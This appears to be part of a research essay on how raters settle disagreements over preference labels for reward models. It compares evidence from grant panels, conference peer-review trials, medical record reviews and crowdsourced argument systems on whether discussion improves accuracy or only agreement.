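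Blind re-labeling also requires many extra labels when raters often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. In the public dataset that *Whose Gold?* examined, raters disagreed on about half of the comparisons, so a third label for every disagreement would bring the average to 2.5 labels per comparison. If the disagreement comes from taste, the third label only shows one more person's preference. Re-labeling a random sample blind takes fewer labels and shows how common slips are, but it corrects only the slips in the sample.

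A reviewer who works blind can't benefit from the rater's evidence, such as a note that bleach damages wool. The operator can show Paul the note after he has recorded his own label, much as Scale AI's reviewers solve a problem themselves before talking to the first expert. Paul might then cling to his first answer. Conitzer (2023) tested for this effect in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* by showing some reviewers a flawed version of a paper and then a corrected one. Their revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen only the correct version. This suggests that people can abandon a recorded judgment given new evidence, although Paul would have to admit that he was wrong, which may be harder than responding to a corrected paper.

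Even if Paul labels blind, Ruth has a reason to guess his taste when her pay depends on matching his labels, and the operator may still remove her for disagreeing. The operator can instead use his blind labels only to correct the data. To catch careless raters, it can score them on comparisons in which one response contains an error that anyone can verify, where knowing Paul's taste doesn't help.

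## Does discussing a disagreement make labels more accurate or only more alike?

When raters disagree about a comparison, the operator usually wants a single label for the reward model. A vote, an adjudicator's ruling or a discussion can each supply one. In a discussion, unlike the other two, raters hear each other's reasons before the label is final. This can help raters correct their own mistakes, but they can also persuade the only rater with the right answer to abandon it.

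### What happens to the minority view

Suppose three raters compare the two answers about the wool rug, and only Ruth picks A, the safe one. A majority vote makes the label B. Ruth still thinks A is better, and a developer who keeps all three labels can see that one rater disagreed. But the vote doesn't record her reason, so nobody else finds out about the bleach.

An adjudicator can side with Ruth even when every other rater disagrees with her. How much this helps depends on the adjudicator's accuracy and on which comparisons reach him. Suppose two raters each pick the better response 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 42 percent of comparisons and are both wrong on 9 percent. If the adjudicator is also right 70 percent of the time, 21.6 percent of the final labels are wrong, the same as in a majority vote of three such raters. If he is right 90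 percent of the time, he gets a tenth of the disputes wrong, and the total falls to 9 + 4.2 = 13.2 percent. Even an adjudicator who is always right can't correct the 9 percent, because he doesn't review comparisons on which the raters agree.

Some procedures also recheck unanimous verdicts. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three AI models judged whether AI-written reviews had caught errors that the researchers had planted in scientific papers. The three agreed in 93.5 percent of 4,084 judgments. After the researchers rechecked some verdicts against the papers, the share with no dissent fell to 91.6 percent. The recheck therefore contradicted all three models in about 2 percent of cases, which an adjudicator who saw only split votes would have missed.

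Discussion can remove a minority view from the record. If Ruth gives in and changes her label, the file shows three votes for B. Scores from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, suggest how often lone critics give in. Reviewers there can revise their scores after the paper's authors reply and the reviewers talk. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found that about three in ten of the papers that stayed in the competition had one reviewer whose score was at least two points below everyone else's. That reviewer raised the score about half the time. The conference accepted 53 percent of the papers whose lone critic raised the score, compared with 19 percent of those whose critic didn't.

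Reviewers who had scored a paper far higher than their colleagues did rarely lowered their scores. The medical reviewers who saw invented scores, by contrast, lowered high scores more readily than they raised low ones. The authors' replies may explain the difference, since authors argue only for higher scores.

A group can also compromise. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, analyzed 24,897 proposals for European Union research grants. Three experts scored each proposal separately on a 100-point scale, then met and agreed on a score. On average, the agreed score was only 0.3 points higher than the mean of the three separate scores, and the two correlated at 0.96. The correlation was still 0.91 when one expert had differed sharply from the other two. So in most cases, a dissenter moved the agreed score about as much as she would have moved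 a simple average. Raters who must choose between A and B have no middle score to agree on, so the final label must go against one side.

### Agreement within groups and between them

Suppose the same two raters, each right 70 percent of the time, discuss every disagreement until they agree. If the one who is right always persuades the other, the only wrong labels left are the 9 percent on which both were wrong. If each is equally likely to give in, they also settle half of their disagreements wrongly, so 9 + 21 = 30 percent of the labels are wrong, the same as for one rater working alone. The raters end up in complete agreement either way, so their agreement can't be used to tell whether discussion made the labels more accurate.

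A second pair that discusses the same comparisons separately provides better evidence. If good arguments win, each pair is right 91 percent of the time, and the two pairs agree on 0.91² + 0.09² = 84 percent of comparisons. If chance decides who gives in, each pair is right 70 percent of the time, and they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent, the same rate as two individuals who had never discussed anything.

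| How raters settle disputes | Agreement within a pair | Wrong labels | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 58% | 30% | 58% |
| The rater who is right persuades the other | 100% | 9% | 84% |
| Either is equally likely to give in | 100% | 30% | 58% |
| They choose the longer response | 100% | 30% | 67% |

The last row assumes that the longer response is the better one half the time. Both pairs apply the same habit, so they agree more often than individuals would, although their labels are no more accurate. A rise in agreement between groups therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that discussion made the labels more accurate. If agreement doesn't rise, the discussions probably did little to correct mistakes.

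### Four panels score the same grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has panels of scientists score research grant applications. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up four panels that imitated NIH's and gave them overlapping sets drawn from 25 real cancer research applications. The 42 participants had reviewed for NIH before. Three panel members read each application and scored it alone, from 1 (the best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members recorded their own.

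Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree about the same item with how much they would disagree if someone had shuffled the scores among the items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the average squared difference. Suppose two reviewers give one application 2 and 3, and another 6 and 7. The squared difference is 1 for each application, while the average squared difference over all six pairs of these four scores is 11.3. Alpha is 1 − 1/11.3, or 0.91. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and a negative value means people disagreed more than they would by chance. Researchers commonly treat values above 0.8 as reliable.

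Pier and colleagues found an alpha of only 0.08 across all the reviewers who had scored an application alone. They then calculated alpha within each panel and between the panels' average scores.

| Alpha | Before discussion | The three reviewers' final scores | The whole panel's final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels (average) | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

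Members of the same panel agreed far more after talking, but the panels didn't agree with each other. Before discussion, reviewers in three panels gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3. The panels' final scores for it were 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0.

Both rows of the table need some correction. NIH expects the other panel members to score within the range the three reviewers have announced, or to say openly that they are departing from it. This rule raises the 0.67 figure whether or not the discussion persuaded anyone, so 0.55 is the better measure of agreement within panels.

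The alpha values between panels, 0.23 before discussion and −0.05 after, cover different sets of applications, because only the discussed ones received final scores. Among those, alpha was already −0.01 before discussion. By this measure, discussion barely changed how much the panels agreed.

Another test does suggest that the panels' scores moved apart. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores rose from 0.7 to 1.3 points after discussion, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. But a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well, so the starting scores had to be fairly similar. There is strong evidence that discussion failed to bring the panels' scores together, but weaker evidence that it drove them apart.

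### What the panels said about scores

The researchers also recorded the meetings and searched the transcripts for what they call score calibration talk, in which reviewers justify a score or challenge someone else's. One example is the remark in the paper's title, which a panel member made to a reviewer who had criticized an application but scored it well. The researchers found 71 instances, totaling about 31 minutes across the four meetings.

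Reviewers explained their own scores 56 times, and someone challenged a colleague's score 15 times. The number of score changes in a panel had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of challenges, but only 0.11 with the number of times reviewers explained their own scores. There were only four panels, so these figures can't establish that the challenges caused the changes.

The transcripts show how a challenge can work. In one panel, three reviewers each announced a final score of 4 for an application. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three changed it to 5. He offered no new fact about the research, but the group settled on what a 4 should mean. Reviewers of the same application in another panel finished with an average of 3.0, though both panels had started at 3.0.

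Teams can also develop local rules for preference labels. NVIDIA's raters had to decide whether one response was slightly or much better than another, and two teams could each settle on a different meaning of "much better."

### Hospital records and conference papers

Doctors who review each other's work show the same pattern. Thirteen physicians examined the records of 95 hospital patients who had suffered serious complications, such as kidney failure. They rated how far care had caused the complication and how good the care had been. Then they discussed their differences in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated the records again. Reliability runs from 0, for ratings that are only noise, to 1, for perfectly consistent ratings.

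| Reliability | Same pair, before | Same pair, after | Different pairs, before | Different pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did care cause the problem? | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care? | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Discussion raised agreement within pairs by about 0.25 and agreement between pairs by 0.03 or 0.04. Even before discussing a record, partners agreed with each other more than other physicians did, probably because they had learned each other's standards from earlier cases. If Ruth and Ines regularly settle disputes together, their first-pass labels may likewise become too similar to count as two independent opinions.

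Other studies also found that discussion did little to increase agreement between groups. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues, who randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 grant applications. Discussion did not make the judgments more reliable, though there was plenty of room for improvement. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* gives a reliability of about 0.23 for individual reviewers in that study. In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after.

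Arbuzov and colleagues used a simulation to show how convergence can be harmful, not just useless. They created papers of known quality and gave them reviews as noisy as ICLR's first-round reviews. Then they matched simulated reviewers to real ones by starting score and distance from their colleagues' scores, and changed each simulated score as the real reviewers had changed theirs. The simulated reviewers had learned nothing new about the papers.

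With the 2025 data, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that truly belonged in the top 32 percent fell from 61.3 to 57.7 percent. Some of the low scores had been correct, and raising them let weaker papers displace better ones. About half of the displaced papers deserved a place, compared with a third of the papers that replaced them.

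Real reviewers at ICLR do receive new information, because authors answer criticisms and sometimes improve their papers. We can't tell from the scores how often a reviewer changed one because of a good answer. Most of the increase in agreement at ICLR came from rising scores on papers that the conference later accepted, which moved those papers away from the rest. Higher agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers of the same paper moved much closer together. Alpha can rise for the same reason, since wider gaps between items increase the disagreement expected by chance.

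### When argument corrects mistakes

Discussion has also produced large gains in accuracy. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) built a system that puts two online workers who answered a question differently into a private chat. Each can respond to the other's particular mistake, and either can end the chat if agreement seems impossible. The workers first had to pass a training course that included lessons on making a good argument.

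In one task, workers decided whether a sentence supported a claim, such as that someone had lived in a certain place. Individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points. An earlier system, MicroTalk, raised accuracy by 6.8 points on the same kind of task by showing workers a single prewritten argument for the other answer and letting them reconsider. Workers can't ask follow-up questions of a prewritten argument, and it won't address misunderstandings that its writer didn't anticipate.

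In another task, a word-association game with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. Earlier experiments found that influence can improve individual answers while making majorities worse, but here the final accuracy was too high for many majorities to be wrong. If every question has the same number of answers and 1.2 percent of all answers are wrong, at most 2.4 percent of questions can have half or more of their answers wrong.

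The instructions contributed to the result. In pilot tests, Chen and colleagues noticed that arguments were more convincing when they referred to the task guidelines. They rewrote the guidelines for the first task as five short, named rules that workers could cite. A worker who had misread a rule could then see where she had gone wrong.

Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025) studied a slower kind of discussion in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*. Five people read 21 papers on conservation and classified each in 23 ways, such as by the type of threat to a species. They first worked alone, then received a list of their disagreements and could correct obvious mistakes. They then met, pointed to the passages that supported their answers, and could revise those answers again. The facilitator reminded them that they didn't have to agree.

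Most disagreements disappeared after discussion. The most common cause of disagreement was a simple mistake, such as overlooking something in the text, ahead of differences in interpretation and unclear categories. This is good evidence that discussion can fix oversights, because a reader who has missed a sentence can go back and find it.

The study is weaker evidence on how accurate the final answers were. The researchers had no answer key, so they used the rate at which people changed their answers as a measure of validity. Someone who often changed her answers was counted as less accurate, whether she had found mistakes or given in to a confident colleague. The facilitator had also made the original classifications that the study was checking, which may have made some participants reluctant to keep disagreeing.

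The first meeting took more than three hours to cover one paper. Sending out the list in advance cut this to about an hour per paper, because people had already reread the disputed passages. A labeling team could likewise return a disputed comparison to both raters before they talk. With only two options, though, a rater who learns that somebody disagreed also knows what that person chose. The operator could hide which comparisons were disputed by returning some undisputed ones as well.

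### Can anyone demonstrate the answer?

One explanation for these conflicting results is that discussion improves accuracy when someone can demonstrate the right answer. Ruth can show that bleach damages wool by pointing to the care label on a rug. Ines only has to read the label; she doesn't have to trust Ruth's judgment or care about her approval. A grant reviewer has no comparable way to prove that an application deserves a 3 instead of a 5.

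The explanation fits most of the evidence. Chen and colleagues' workers could cite a rule, and Beher and colleagues' readers could point to a sentence. The grant and conference reviewers could identify particular flaws but then had to decide how much each should count.

The physicians had the patients' records in front of them and resolved factual discrepancies, yet agreement between different pairs hardly improved afterwards. A record may show what the doctors did but not whether it caused the complication, so people with the same documents can still draw different conclusions.

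Demonstrable answers don't guarantee success either. Cicero's chats raised accuracy by more than twice as much as MicroTalk's prewritten arguments, though both used the same kind of question. The person who is right also needs time to explain and a listener willing to follow the explanation.

Some of the contrast between these studies may also come from how the researchers measured success. The grant and hospital studies compared separate groups but had no known answers, while Cicero's questions had known answers but its main results don't compare separate groups that discussed the same question. A stronger test would give several groups the same mix of factual and disputed items and measure both accuracy and agreement between groups.

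*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separates two sources of uncertainty, ambiguity and disagreement. An item is ambiguous when individuals are unsure of their own answers, perhaps because they lack context, and disputed when people are confident but choose differently. Chen and Zhang measured both in ratings of word similarity and of toxicity in online comments. They added context to ambiguous items, and for disputed items they had a group deliberate and write new guidelines.

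In the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21 percent for the word pairs and 26 percent for the comments. In the most disputed tenth, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22 percent for the word pairs and 11 percent for the comments. But when everyone received extra context for every item, disagreement rose slightly. Information that resolves a rater's doubts can also give raters firmer grounds for opposite opinions. Chen and Zhang also cite earlier work in which deliberation failed because the raters lacked the context they needed.

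Their results concern uncertainty, not accuracy. A comment has no correct toxicity score to look up, and another group might have written different guidelines that reduced disagreement just as much.

Preference labels often depend on both facts and taste. Talking to Ruth should make Ines's label more accurate if Ines picked B because she didn't know about the bleach, but not if she knew and prefers a warmer answer.

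An operator can adopt rules that let raters settle some questions of taste, for example a rule that an answer loses if following it would damage the user's property. Wen and colleagues took this approach when they told raters to reach consensus from the written guidelines and not from personal judgment. Separate groups should agree more when they can all cite the same clear rule, but they would agree just as well on a rule that users dislike. Their agreement shows only that they are consistently applying a judgment of taste that the rule's writer made for everyone.

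### When the whole group misses the same thing

Discussion can't bring out a fact that none of the participants knows. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested this with panels of up to eight AI models that reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. The study followed the models through independent review, replies from the papers' authors, discussion and a final decision, and compared the results with the human judgments recorded at each stage.

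Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. The eight reviews combined missed between 33 and 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

The models moved together through the replies, the discussion and the final decision, and the errors they shared persisted. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that the models' scores became closer to each other after the models read each other's reviews, but no more consistent with human scores.

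The choice of reviews also affected the final decision. Nine AI models acting as adjudicators unanimously contradicted the conference on 11.2 percent of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read human ones. Some of this gap is expected because the conference based its own decisions on the human reviews. Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, since those of the two NeurIPS committees correlated only modestly.

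Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, instructions that discouraged conformity and prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Human raters may be easier to help, because their errors were much less correlated in this study. But the study's reviewers came from a large research community, whereas a labeling team may have learned its standards from one person. If Paul has taught all his raters to reward thoroughness and none of them knows about bleach, they can discuss the rug at length and still choose B.

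## Whose opinion wins in a discussion?

When two raters settle a disagreement by talking, one has to give in, and it matters whether the same kind of person keeps winning. If Paul always prefers formatted answers, Ines always prefers plain ones, and Paul wins three-quarters of their disputes, the reward model learns as strong a preference for formatting as it did from Nora's reversals. Researchers have studied three likely winners: the first to speak, the most senior and the most forceful.

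### Does the first speaker steer the group?

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tested this at ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference (*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, 2023). Each paper typically had three or four reviewers, who each wrote a review and scored the paper from 1 to 6. They then discussed the paper in writing without seeing each other's names, under an area chair who knew who they were.

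The trial used 1,544 papers with middling average scores, each with at least one score of 4 or more and at least one of 3 or less. For a random half of the papers, the organizers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. The second request was necessary because many reviewers never join the discussion. Without it, supporters might have taken part more often in one half and critics in the other, which could have affected the decisions regardless of who spoke first. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the experiment.

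Reviewers could ignore the request, but the intended person opened 53 percent of the discussions when supporters were asked to open and 59 percent when critics were. The openers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. Yet the conference accepted 21 percent of the papers in the first group and 25 percent in the second. An earlier version of the paper, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), gives a p-value of 0.12 for this difference, so if the request had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large about one time in eight. The difference is also the opposite of what herding would produce, since papers did slightly better when critics were asked to open.

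The trial could still have missed a small effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points against the papers with positive openers to 1 point in their favor. The requests switched the opener from the most negative to the most positive reviewer in about 44 percent of papers. If the requests affected decisions only through these switches, dividing the difference by 0.44 gives the effect of a switch. At the favorable end of the interval, a positive opener would raise a paper's chance of acceptance by only about 2 points. The same calculation for reviewers' average score gives less than a tenth of a point.

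The unfavorable end is much further from zero, so the trial doesn't rule out that a critic who opens helps a paper. Openers in the group where critics went first raised their own scores by an average of 0.20, and Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that other reviewers may have followed this softening instead of the original criticism. The evidence that critics who open help papers is weak, because the difference in acceptance rates could easily be due to chance.

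Reviewers' scores moved closer together, even though reviewers didn't follow the opener. The standard deviation of a paper's scores started at about 1.1 and fell by 0.23 in one group and 0.21 in the other. The trial can detect herding toward the opener but not toward the average, and an invented example shows why. Three reviewers start with scores of 2, 4 and 6, then move halfway toward either the group's average or the opener's score.

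| Reviewers move halfway toward | Final scores if the 6 opens | Final scores if the 2 opens |
|---|---|---|
| The group's average | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| The opener's score | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4 |

The spread halves in every case. The averages differ, at 5 and 3, only when reviewers move toward the opener, and the researchers were testing for a difference like that. Movement toward the average produces the same scores whoever opens, so they cannot detect it by comparing the two groups. The reviewers may still have influenced each other a great deal, whether by correcting mistakes or by conforming.

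### Why older experiments found an effect

In experiments by McGuire and colleagues (1987), the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the members' combined opinions before the discussion did. *The Equalization Phenomenon* (Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna, 1991) also found that the first person to advocate a decision had more influence than those who spoke later.

In both experiments, people chose when to speak. Those who spoke first may also have been more energetic or assertive, and might have won the argument whenever they spoke. *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams* supports this explanation. There, people whose teammates saw them as leaders talked more, especially in the first fifth of the session, but people assigned to lead did not talk significantly more at any stage.

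A first proposal can also predict the outcome without causing it. If three of four raters already prefer response A, the first to speak will probably propose A and the group will probably choose it, but the result would have been the same if another of the three had spoken first.

Suzanne Weisband addressed part of this problem in 1992 by choosing some of the first speakers at random. They had much less influence than people who had chosen to go first. But everyone in the group knew the choice was random, so they may not have treated the first speaker as a leader. At ICML, the other reviewers didn't know the organizers had asked someone to start the discussion, so an assigned opener looked like a volunteer. The ICML experiment is therefore the better test of speaking order, while the older experiments show what happens when forceful people are free to go first.

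Weisband also found that openers swayed the group when they spoke after some general discussion but before anyone had proposed a decision. By then, speakers have some idea of what the others think and can propose something they are likely to accept. Some of their apparent influence may therefore be skill at guessing what the group will decide.

### Senior and junior reviewers

In *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other in peer review discussions*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) studied rank at UAI 2022, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. They randomly divided papers and reviewers into two groups. Reviewers in only one group could see the names of a paper's other reviewers during the discussion. A meta-reviewer then decided whether to accept the paper.

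Rastogi and colleagues classified professors and professional researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as junior. They studied papers with at least one reviewer of each kind, 242 in each group. They counted an acceptance as closest to the reviewer with the highest initial score, and a rejection as closest to the reviewer with the lowest.

| Whose initial score was closest to the decision? | Names visible | Names hidden |
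|---|---|---|
| Only senior reviewers' | 50% | 40% |
| Only junior reviewers' | 25% | 29% |
| A tie between senior and junior | 25% | 31% |

Senior reviewers won more often even when names were hidden, but this is partly because there were more of them, so the comparison between the columns is more informative. If each paper scores 1 when a senior reviewer won, −1 when a junior one did and 0 for a tie, the average is 0.26 with names visible and 0.11 with names hidden (p = 0.04).

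This is moderate evidence that visible rank adds influence. The researchers compared several outcomes, and the p-value for this one, 0.04, is only just below the usual threshold. Senior people also wrote a slightly larger share of the reviews in the group with visible names, 63 percent compared with 60, which could account for a little of the difference.

The meta-reviewers saw the names in both groups, so even if they always deferred to professors, that alone would not explain the difference between the columns. The extra influence presumably came from how reviewers treated each other. But the 40 percent in the second column may include deference by meta-reviewers, who could see the names that were hidden from the other reviewers.

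Senior reviewers posted an average of 0.40 messages per paper when names were visible and 0.49 when they were hidden, so they didn't gain influence by talking more. Junior reviewers posted almost equally often in both groups (0.57 and 0.58 messages), so seeing professors' names didn't keep them from posting. They may have argued less firmly or conceded sooner, but message counts don't measure that.

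Rastogi and colleagues call the senior reviewers' extra influence "undue". The trial can't show whether that influence made decisions worse, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. In Dubrovsky and colleagues' experiment, a high-status member dominated three low-status ones in face-to-face meetings, but the inequality was pronounced only when that member's expertise was relevant to the decision. Deferring to relevant expertise can be sensible. If Paul knows about textiles, Ines should listen to him about the rug, but his rank alone isn't evidence that he knows about bleach.

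Rank probably matters more when nobody can prove who is right, as when raters state a preference between two equally accurate responses. In *Reducing Status Effects with Computer-Mediated Communication*, Tan, Wei and colleagues ran matching experiments in Singapore and the United States and found that high-status group members had more influence on questions of preference than on questions with a correct answer.

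### Confidence, talk and laughter

People often treat confidence as a sign that someone knows the answer. Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making*, using groups of two to four people who couldn't speak to each other. Each group briefly saw four blurred patterns and had to find the one with a different orientation. Each person privately entered an answer and a confidence rating, and then everyone slid their fingers across a shared touchscreen until they agreed on a location.

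Groups were more likely to adopt a member's private answer if it was correct, but also if that member was more confident in it. Confidence mattered less in larger groups, especially when the confident person was wrong. If the same is true of raters, a pair settling a dispute is more likely than a group of four to adopt a confident person's mistake. On average, the groups did better than their typical member but worse than their best one, so the best member's answer didn't always win.

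Research by Asher Koriat, cited in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gives another reason why confidence is an unreliable guide. He found that confidence reflects how likely a person is to give the same answer again, not how likely the answer is to be right. A rater who has rewarded long answers for months may feel very sure when she picks another long answer, because she would pick it every time.

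A good argument can outweigh confidence. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, someone who knows the correct answer can sometimes persuade others without sounding sure, but confidence should matter most on questions of judgment, where arguments are hard to formulate. If Ruth simply feels that response A has a better tone, Ines has little to judge by except how sure Ruth seems.

Talkative people can gain influence too. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) compared groups' numerical estimates before and after discussion. A group was significantly more likely to become more accurate if its most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth. This held in a reanalysis of earlier data and in a new experiment. The most talkative member resembles the central person in Becker's networks, except that Becker assigned the central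 position at random and the talkative member gains it by talking.

A single remark can also be forceful. In *Laughter and the Chair*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2019) returned to recordings of grant panels to examine the social pressures on reviewers' scores. They studied five cases in which a panelist announced a new score immediately after someone had commented on the scoring. The comment could be as slight as a colleague replying, "Yeah, that was generous," to a reviewer who had said that her 4 was probably generous. The colleague has then told her, in front of everyone, that her score looks wrong.

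As their title suggests, Pier and colleagues were interested in pressures such as laughter and the chair's involvement. Laughter can make a challenge easier to deliver and harder to resist, since a reviewer who argues with a joke may seem to lack a sense of humor. A chair's remark carries authority. But the five cases are better evidence of how these pressures might work than of how strong they are, because Pier and colleagues chose them for their changed scores. The cases can't show how often reviewers laughed, or listened to the chair, and kept their scores.

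In *Reaching beyond the review of research evidence*, a study of a group that developed medical guidelines, members thought that men, people of higher status and good speakers had more influence. One member also recommended arguing only about familiar subjects. These were the members' impressions, and people may not notice what persuaded them.

### How raters' discussions differ

The ICML reviewers had written full reviews before discussion began. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest this may have anchored them to their own opinions and weakened any first-speaker effect. The reviewers' analytical task may also have encouraged them to weigh the arguments. Some raters, like NVIDIA's, briefly explain their choices, but many only click on a response. If Ines hasn't written down any reasons, Ruth's opening argument may be the only one she has considered.

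The conference also expected reviewers to read each other's reviews before joining the discussion, so a reviewer who opened by repeating her own told the others little new. In a labeling dispute, the first message may be the first explanation the other rater sees. For both reasons, the first speaker could have more influence among raters than at ICML, though we can't estimate how much more from the trial.

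Wen and colleagues' raters would also have had less time than the grant panels. At their daily pace, an eight-hour day would allow about 12 minutes for each comparison, including any discussion, whereas the panels spent about 15 minutes on discussion alone. *Making better decisions in groups* describes status and confidence as shortcuts people use to judge who is reliable. A small group with no time pressure can correct those first impressions by examining the evidence behind each opinion. Hurried raters probably rely more on the shortcuts, and a rater paid per comparison loses money by continuing to argue.

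The largest difference from UAI may be that raters sometimes answer to the person they are arguing with. A senior reviewer at UAI couldn't reject a junior reviewer's work or lower her pay, but Paul can do both to Ruth. If visible names gave professors extra influence without that power, a reviewer who controls a rater's income may gain more. But the gap in knowledge between a professor and a graduate student is probably larger than the gap between Paul and Ruth, which may explain some of the deference at UAI. Experts may also win partly because they hold out longer, as the most highly cited reviewers did when they saw invented scores.

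### Hiding names

The simplest safeguard is to let raters discuss a comparison as "Rater 1" and "Rater 2". Moving the discussion from a meeting room to a chat window may not be enough. In Dubrovsky and colleagues' experiment, influence was more equal over e-mail, and low-status members were as likely as high-status ones to advocate a decision first. But Weisband, Schneider and Connolly (1993), in *Participation Equality and Influence*, expected the same result in three-person groups and didn't find it. In *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (1995), they reported three experiments in which status differences persisted in electronic discussions, and concluded that status labels affect influence more than the medium does. If a chat window displays "senior reviewer" next to Paul's messages, his opinion will probably still carry extra weight.

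The operator should also hide names from whoever makes the final decision. Otherwise an adjudicator can side with Paul because of who he is, just as the UAI meta-reviewers could side with professors.

Messages from anonymous reviewers at UAI were rated about as polite as messages from named ones, although some organizers worry that anonymous people will be rude. A language model scored the messages from 1 to 5 for politeness, and the averages were 3.73 with names hidden and 3.71 with names visible. The meta-reviewers could identify everyone, which may have kept the anonymous reviewers polite. Labeling software can have the same effect by letting a moderator who plays no part in the decision look up names after a complaint.

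Anonymity didn't make the UAI reviewers feel noticeably freer to disagree. Those who could see names rated their comfort in expressing an opinion at 4.10 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than a quarter of the reviewers answered the survey, and those who felt intimidated may have been less likely to respond. One respondent said that well-known researchers sometimes reveal their identities in anonymous discussions to get their way. Paul could reveal his without trying, since a dozen raters who read his corrections every day will recognize his writing.

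Hiding names also hides a colleague's background, which can be useful information. Some respondents said that junior reviewers learn from senior ones when they know who is senior, and others proposed revealing names after the discussion ends. That might suit a conference, where the same reviewers may not meet again. But raters will probably argue with each other again the next day, and Ruth would learn more about what Paul likes each time his name was revealed. Letting raters cite evidence instead of credentials would be safer. For example, if Ruth used to clean carpets for a living, she could link to a wool manufacturer's care instructions.

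Even anonymous raters can dominate by writing more or sounding certain. A grant panel member interviewed for *‘Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?’* said that in meetings, good chairs thank the talkative person and ask to hear from two more people before anyone scores. This technique depends on a chair who isn't trying to win, so a labeling operator should choose a chair who hasn't judged the comparison and has no say over the raters' pay.

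## What spreads through calibration meetings and annotator forums?

When Ruth and Ines settle a dispute, they decide one label. When a team lead goes through sample items at a calibration meeting, or someone answers a question on an annotator forum, the outcome can also affect comparisons that nobody has labeled yet. The effect depends on whether raters come away with a general standard, such as "an unsupported claim counts against an answer", or a verdict on one item, such as "answer B wins here".

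### How a verdict becomes a rule

Suppose a team's guidelines include that standard about unsupported claims. At a meeting, the lead shows a comparison in which a user asks how often to descale a kettle. Answer A gives a sensible interval. Answer B gives the same interval, adds some useful tips, and asserts without evidence that most people don't descale often enough. The lead thinks the claim is too trivial to matter and announces that B wins, without explaining why.

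Ruth concludes that unsupported claims don't matter when nothing depends on them, while Ines concludes that useful tips outweigh an unsupported claim. A week later, both compare two answers to a question about taking two medicines together. The longer answer offers useful tips and an unsupported assurance that the combination is safe. Ruth picks the shorter answer and Ines picks the longer one, and each thinks she is following the lead. If Ines then trains a newcomer, she may pass on her rule as the team's policy. The written guidelines haven't changed, so a developer who reads them would not expect Ines's label.

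Raters need examples as well as standards, because examples show them what the words mean. *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) surveyed 35 examiners for GCSEs, which English pupils take at 16, about how they learn to mark consistently. One wrote that the difference between explanation and description may become clear only after examiners have discussed it. An example is safer when it comes with a reason. If the lead had said that B won because its unsupported claim was trivial, Ines would have known what to do about the medicines.

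Stasson and Hawkes (1995), in *Effect of Group Performance on Subsequent Individual Performance*, found experimentally that after groups discussed one set of judgments and reached consensus, their members' ways of judging became more alike, even on a related set of judgments they later made alone. A first-pass label can therefore reflect a meeting about a different item.

The choice of examples can also shift how a whole group marks. Greatorex and colleagues describe an experiment with an English exam whose mark scheme defined several levels of answer, each worth a range of marks. Some examiners received sample scripts from the middle of each range, others received scripts that had barely reached the level, and a third group received none. The examiners with mid-range samples marked more strictly than the rest, perhaps because they mistook a typical script for the minimum needed to reach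 a level.

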